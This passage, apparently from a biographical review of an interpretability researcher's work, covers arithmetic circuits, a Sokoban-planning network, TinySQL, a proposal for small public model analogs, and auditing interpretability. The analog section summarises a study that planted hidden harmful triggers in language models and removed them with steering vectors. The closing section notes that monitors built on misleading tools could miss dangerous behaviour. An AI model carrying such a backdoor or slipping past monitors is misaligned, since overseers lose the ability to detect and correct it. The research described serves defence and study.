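One partial resemblance is that pre-trained language models seem to have dedicated parts for long carries. Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, found that a few heads in the models' middle layers control the carry, with different heads handling carries of different lengths. But the heads do not process the whole sum at once, and the models struggle with long numbers. Quirke's small networks pass the carry from column to column instead, which may be why they stay accurate over more digits.

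*Can LLMs Subtract Numbers?* (2025), a study of eight pre-trained language models, reports that subtraction is much less accurate than addition, mainly when the answer is negative. The models often get the size of the answer right but leave out the minus sign, even though they represent the sign internally. Quirke's networks have to output a sign before any digit and are trained on little besides arithmetic, so their success does not suggest an easy fix for general-purpose models.

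The objection is weaker against the 2024 proposal to insert verified circuits into language models, because an inserted circuit would use its own algorithm regardless of how the larger model had learned to add. The difficulty is keeping the circuit intact while training the rest of the model around it. The authors had not managed that without losing accuracy, even in a four-layer network.

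## FAR.AI, Martian and work beyond arithmetic, 2024 to 2026

While the arithmetic study was still expanding, Quirke took two jobs in AI safety, first as a research project manager at FAR.AI in Berkeley, California, and then at Martian, an interpretability company. The exact dates are unclear. FAR.AI credited him on an article in July 2024, when his six-month grant from that February may still have been running. A paper from October 2025 lists him at Martian, as does a revision of another paper from some time after 19 May 2025, so he may have moved by the middle of that year.

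His title at Martian is less certain. Apart Research calls him a research lead at Martian and a research project manager at FAR.AI, though it may simply be repeating what Quirke told it. The heading of his FAR.AI profile has "Research Project Manager" directly above "Martian", but the text below uses that title only for his past job at FAR.AI. The heading probably combines his old title with his new employer, so research lead is the more likely title at Martian. His most recent paper, from June 2026, gives Martian as his affiliation and no job title.

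### A network that walks in circles

The FAR.AI article, *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), is about a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next and can keep computing while the player stands still. It learned by trial and error over two billion steps, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step.

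In 2019, Guez and colleagues found that a network of this kind solves more levels if it gets a few extra steps at the start, during which it can compute but not move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Six extra steps let their network solve another 4.7% of levels. They also noticed that without the extra steps, the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score.

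The researchers concluded that the network walks in circles to gain computing time. Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake does the most harm, and forcing the network to pause six times at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced individual circles with pauses of the same length, the network made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This is good evidence that the walking itself served no purpose in most cases, though the researchers accept that a few circles may be accidents.

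The first version of the study covered only the network's behaviour. In a later version, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. One probe predicted which way a box would move from each square. When the researchers edited the internal values to make this probe predict a different move, the network's actions tended to change to match. So the network stores a plan and acts on it. It is still unclear whether it also searches, by comparing several plans and choosing the best. The researchers found no sign that it holds several plans at once, and could not rule out that it follows elaborate rules of thumb.

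FAR.AI was interested in planning because AI safety researchers have long worried that a network could develop unintended goals during training and then plan towards them. Researchers can practise finding such goals in a small network that plans.

Quirke is second of the seven authors, but his contribution is hard to judge because there is no breakdown of who did what. He may have managed the project, done research on it, or both. FAR.AI's page for the first version, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, names three authors and omits him, but its citation lists all seven.

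Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered the Sokoban network in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which Quirke did not co-author. Their work came closer to the kind of explanation he had sought for addition. They found that the network stores future box movements in separate sets of internal values for different directions, and builds its plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

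### Martian

Martian describes itself as an interpretability company and has offered $1 million in prizes and grants for outside research, with a focus on models that write code. It says it commercialises its research through products, not consulting. Its blog includes several posts on routing, or choosing which language model should handle each request.

Another post announces that Martian hired Fazl Barez, Quirke's co-author on the addition papers. A June 2026 paper lists Barez at both Oxford and Martian, so he seems to have joined the company without leaving the university.

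Martian also has a position paper called *Beyond Monoliths*. ML Anthology and the ACL Anthology do not list it under Quirke's name, but they cover only certain conferences and journals, so he may still be one of its authors.

### Database queries as a middle ground

*TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) is Quirke's main technical paper on language models. It examines how models turn an English request such as "Show me all employee salaries" into `SELECT salary FROM employees`, a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Abir Harrasse, Quirke and Clement Neo share equal credit, and Quirke is the contact author. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

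They chose SQL because it sits between toy tasks and ordinary language. As in arithmetic, there are strict rules and, in this dataset, one right answer to each question. But a model also has to understand English, for instance that "earnings" may refer to a column called "salary". Existing collections of database questions were too varied for controlled experiments, so the team generated its own. The questions have five levels of difficulty:

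1. selecting columns from a table
2. sorting the results
3. counting, averaging or grouping them
4. filtering them
5. combining two tables

The team fine-tuned three existing models on the data. The smallest has two layers and 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the others have about 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The smallest got over 85% of queries exactly right on the third level with synonyms, and the larger two exceeded 98% on most tasks. An appendix gives much lower scores, including 63% for the smallest model on the third level, perhaps because it uses a different measure.

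An early experiment showed that when the request used the same names as the database, the smallest model took the table name from the description of the database and the column names from the request. It never had to connect words in the request to names in the database. The team therefore concentrated on versions of the data with synonyms, where this shortcut fails.

The team used edge attribution patching to find circuits. Ordinary activation patching tests one internal value at a time, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once, by multiplying the change in the value each connection carries by the output's sensitivity to that value. The team took the ten highest-ranking connections from each of 15 batches of prompts and kept those that recurred consistently. They then switched off every attention head that had none of these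 connections.

In the smallest model, 14 of the 32 heads were enough to recover 85.4% accuracy on the simplest queries. The method worked much worse on the larger models, where the top connections mostly involved MLP layers and keeping only the selected heads recovered just 5% to 10%. The team then kept every layer that contained an important head. This was 14 of 24 layers in the 500-million-parameter model and 14 of 16 in the largest, where the circuit included too much of the model to explain much.

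Their second method used sparse autoencoders. These separate networks re-express a model's internal values as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each will match a recognisable concept. The team used the features to select a circuit and measured its overlap with the one found by patching. In the first layer of the smallest model, on the simplest queries, the overlap was 87.5%, compared with 53% for a random selection. Harrasse and colleagues describe the overlap as consistently higher than chance, but in one of their four first-layer comparisons the random selection had the higher overlap, 75% compared with 70%.

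A third method, the logit lens, shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. SQL keywords became likely in earlier layers and table names in later ones, so the model appears to determine the form of a query before filling in the names.

These results are far less complete than the map of the five-digit addition network. They identify which parts matter but give little detail about how those parts work. Patching results also varied a lot between similar prompts, and the authors accept that they may have missed key mechanisms. The dataset and the trained models may be more useful than the circuits, since other researchers can test new methods on them.

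### Small public versions of large models

Quirke and three colleagues at Martian turned to policy in *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which argues that any laboratory releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, should also have to release a small "analog" of it. ML Anthology lists the paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. It names Quirke as second author, but the paper itself lists him last, so the order gives little indication of how much he contributed.

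The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters. The laboratory would train it on the same data, then use distillation to teach it to imitate the large model. The laboratory would have to publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence within three months of deploying the large model. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog, and the laboratory could apply them to the large model without revealing it. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year and mandatory after that, with fines or suspended releases for laboratories that did not comply.

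The four authors present this as a way round the usual conflict between safety rules and innovation, because it would give researchers more to work with at little cost. Their estimate of $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, looks too low. As they acknowledge, training cost rises roughly in line with model size when the data stay the same. An analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters should therefore cost about 0.5% to 5% as much, or roughly $500,000 to $5 million on the budget their figures imply. They reply that an analog can share infrastructure with the main training run, but it would still need its own computation. Even the higher figure would be a modest expense for a frontier laboratory.

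A more serious problem is that a safety method developed on a small model may not work on a large one. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only at frontier scale, in which case researchers could not study it in the analog.

The main evidence comes from steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal values that change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They then took a steering vector from a model with 500 million parameters and adapted it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Other researchers transferred steering vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

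These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size is eightfold, whereas under the proposal the original would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. Narmeen Oozeer, one of the proposal's four authors, also led the hidden-trigger study, so part of the evidence is not independent.

Upadhyay and colleagues concede that research on this kind of transfer is at an early stage. They propose to introduce the policy gradually, keep testing whether methods transfer, and revise the rules as evidence arrives. This plan is sensible for a pilot but a weak basis for their claim elsewhere in the paper that safety methods "reliably transfer" to much larger models.

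They also point to Meta's Llama models, whose published weights have, by their count, supported more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies. This is good evidence that researchers will use open models, but it has less bearing on whether the findings would hold for a much larger model they cannot inspect.

### Auditing interpretability

A second position paper, from the 2026 ACL conference, is about whether anyone should trust interpretability findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with a dispute close to Quirke's earlier subject. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of how small networks carry out group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes the "clock" addition described earlier. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible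 to compare.

The seven authors, including Quirke and Barez, want reviewing to continue after publication. Their proposal has three parts:

- **A shared platform** where researchers can post criticism, failed replications and partial results that would not make a paper.
- **Guidelines** that the community develops from those discussions and can revise at any time.
- **Tools for tracing claims** back to the experiments and assumptions behind them, with a warning to followers of a claim if one of its assumptions turns out to be false.

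An invented medical example shows how an audit might work. A study claims to have found the parts of a model that recognise urgent heart symptoms. The auditors check the data and reproduce the main experiments, but notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "non urgent" directly, they find that the study's conclusion is wrong, because several supposedly important parts have no effect or the opposite one.

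An appendix of advice on forming hypotheses takes an example from Quirke's first project, at the hackathon. The example is BaseAdd, the project's name for adding two digits without a carry, which a network learns because it gives the right answer often enough to be useful. The appendix also warns researchers against assuming that networks prefer elegant algorithms that people can understand, an assumption Quirke's hackathon report had largely relied on.

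One objection is that interpretability is changing so quickly that standards might be obsolete by the time researchers agree on them. Lan and colleagues answer that some general techniques, such as activation patching, steering and circuit discovery, will last, much as good programming habits have outlasted particular tools. They also want guidelines to be minimal and easy to change. Their answer is reasonable for basic precautions, such as checking whether a method still "finds" something in a random network, but less convincing for detailed rules about circuits, which could lose their value if researchers stop looking for circuits.

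The platform also needs users. The authors say they have not yet gathered them and hope the paper will help attract them. Because checking other people's work brings little prestige, they suggest rewarding reviewers with public portfolios of their reviews, but they have not tested whether this would be enough.

### The turn towards practical uses

Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from the goal behind Quirke's arithmetic work, which was to explain fully what a network does. The team is run by Neel Nanda, whose experiment had prompted the hackathon project. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. That December, his team set out a more practical approach of choosing problems for their relevance to safety and judging methods by whether they help.

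Martian shares many of the doubts behind this turn. In its prize announcement, it lists four criticisms a sceptic could make of the field: explanations often fail to generalise, engineers rarely find them useful, they cover only narrow tasks, and the methods do not scale to the largest models. Martian also cites a Google DeepMind study in which sparse autoencoders, one of the main methods in *TinySQL*, did worse than a simple probe at a safety-related task. It wants interpretability methods to compete directly with simple alternatives. It still aims to explain mechanisms, and favours code partly because researchers can run a program and check what it does.

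Quirke's publications since 2024 only partly fit the practical turn. *TinySQL* moved towards realistic tasks, and the analog proposal depends on methods that change a model's behaviour, whether or not anyone fully understands them. But in 2026 he and his co-authors were still revising their detailed account of addition and subtraction.

The case for auditing holds even without full reverse-engineering, because practical tools can also mislead. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain English might give a convincing but false description, and a monitor built on it could then miss dangerous behaviour. Lan and colleagues cite evidence of a similar problem with automated labelling, which can find seemingly meaningful features even in an untrained network with random weights.
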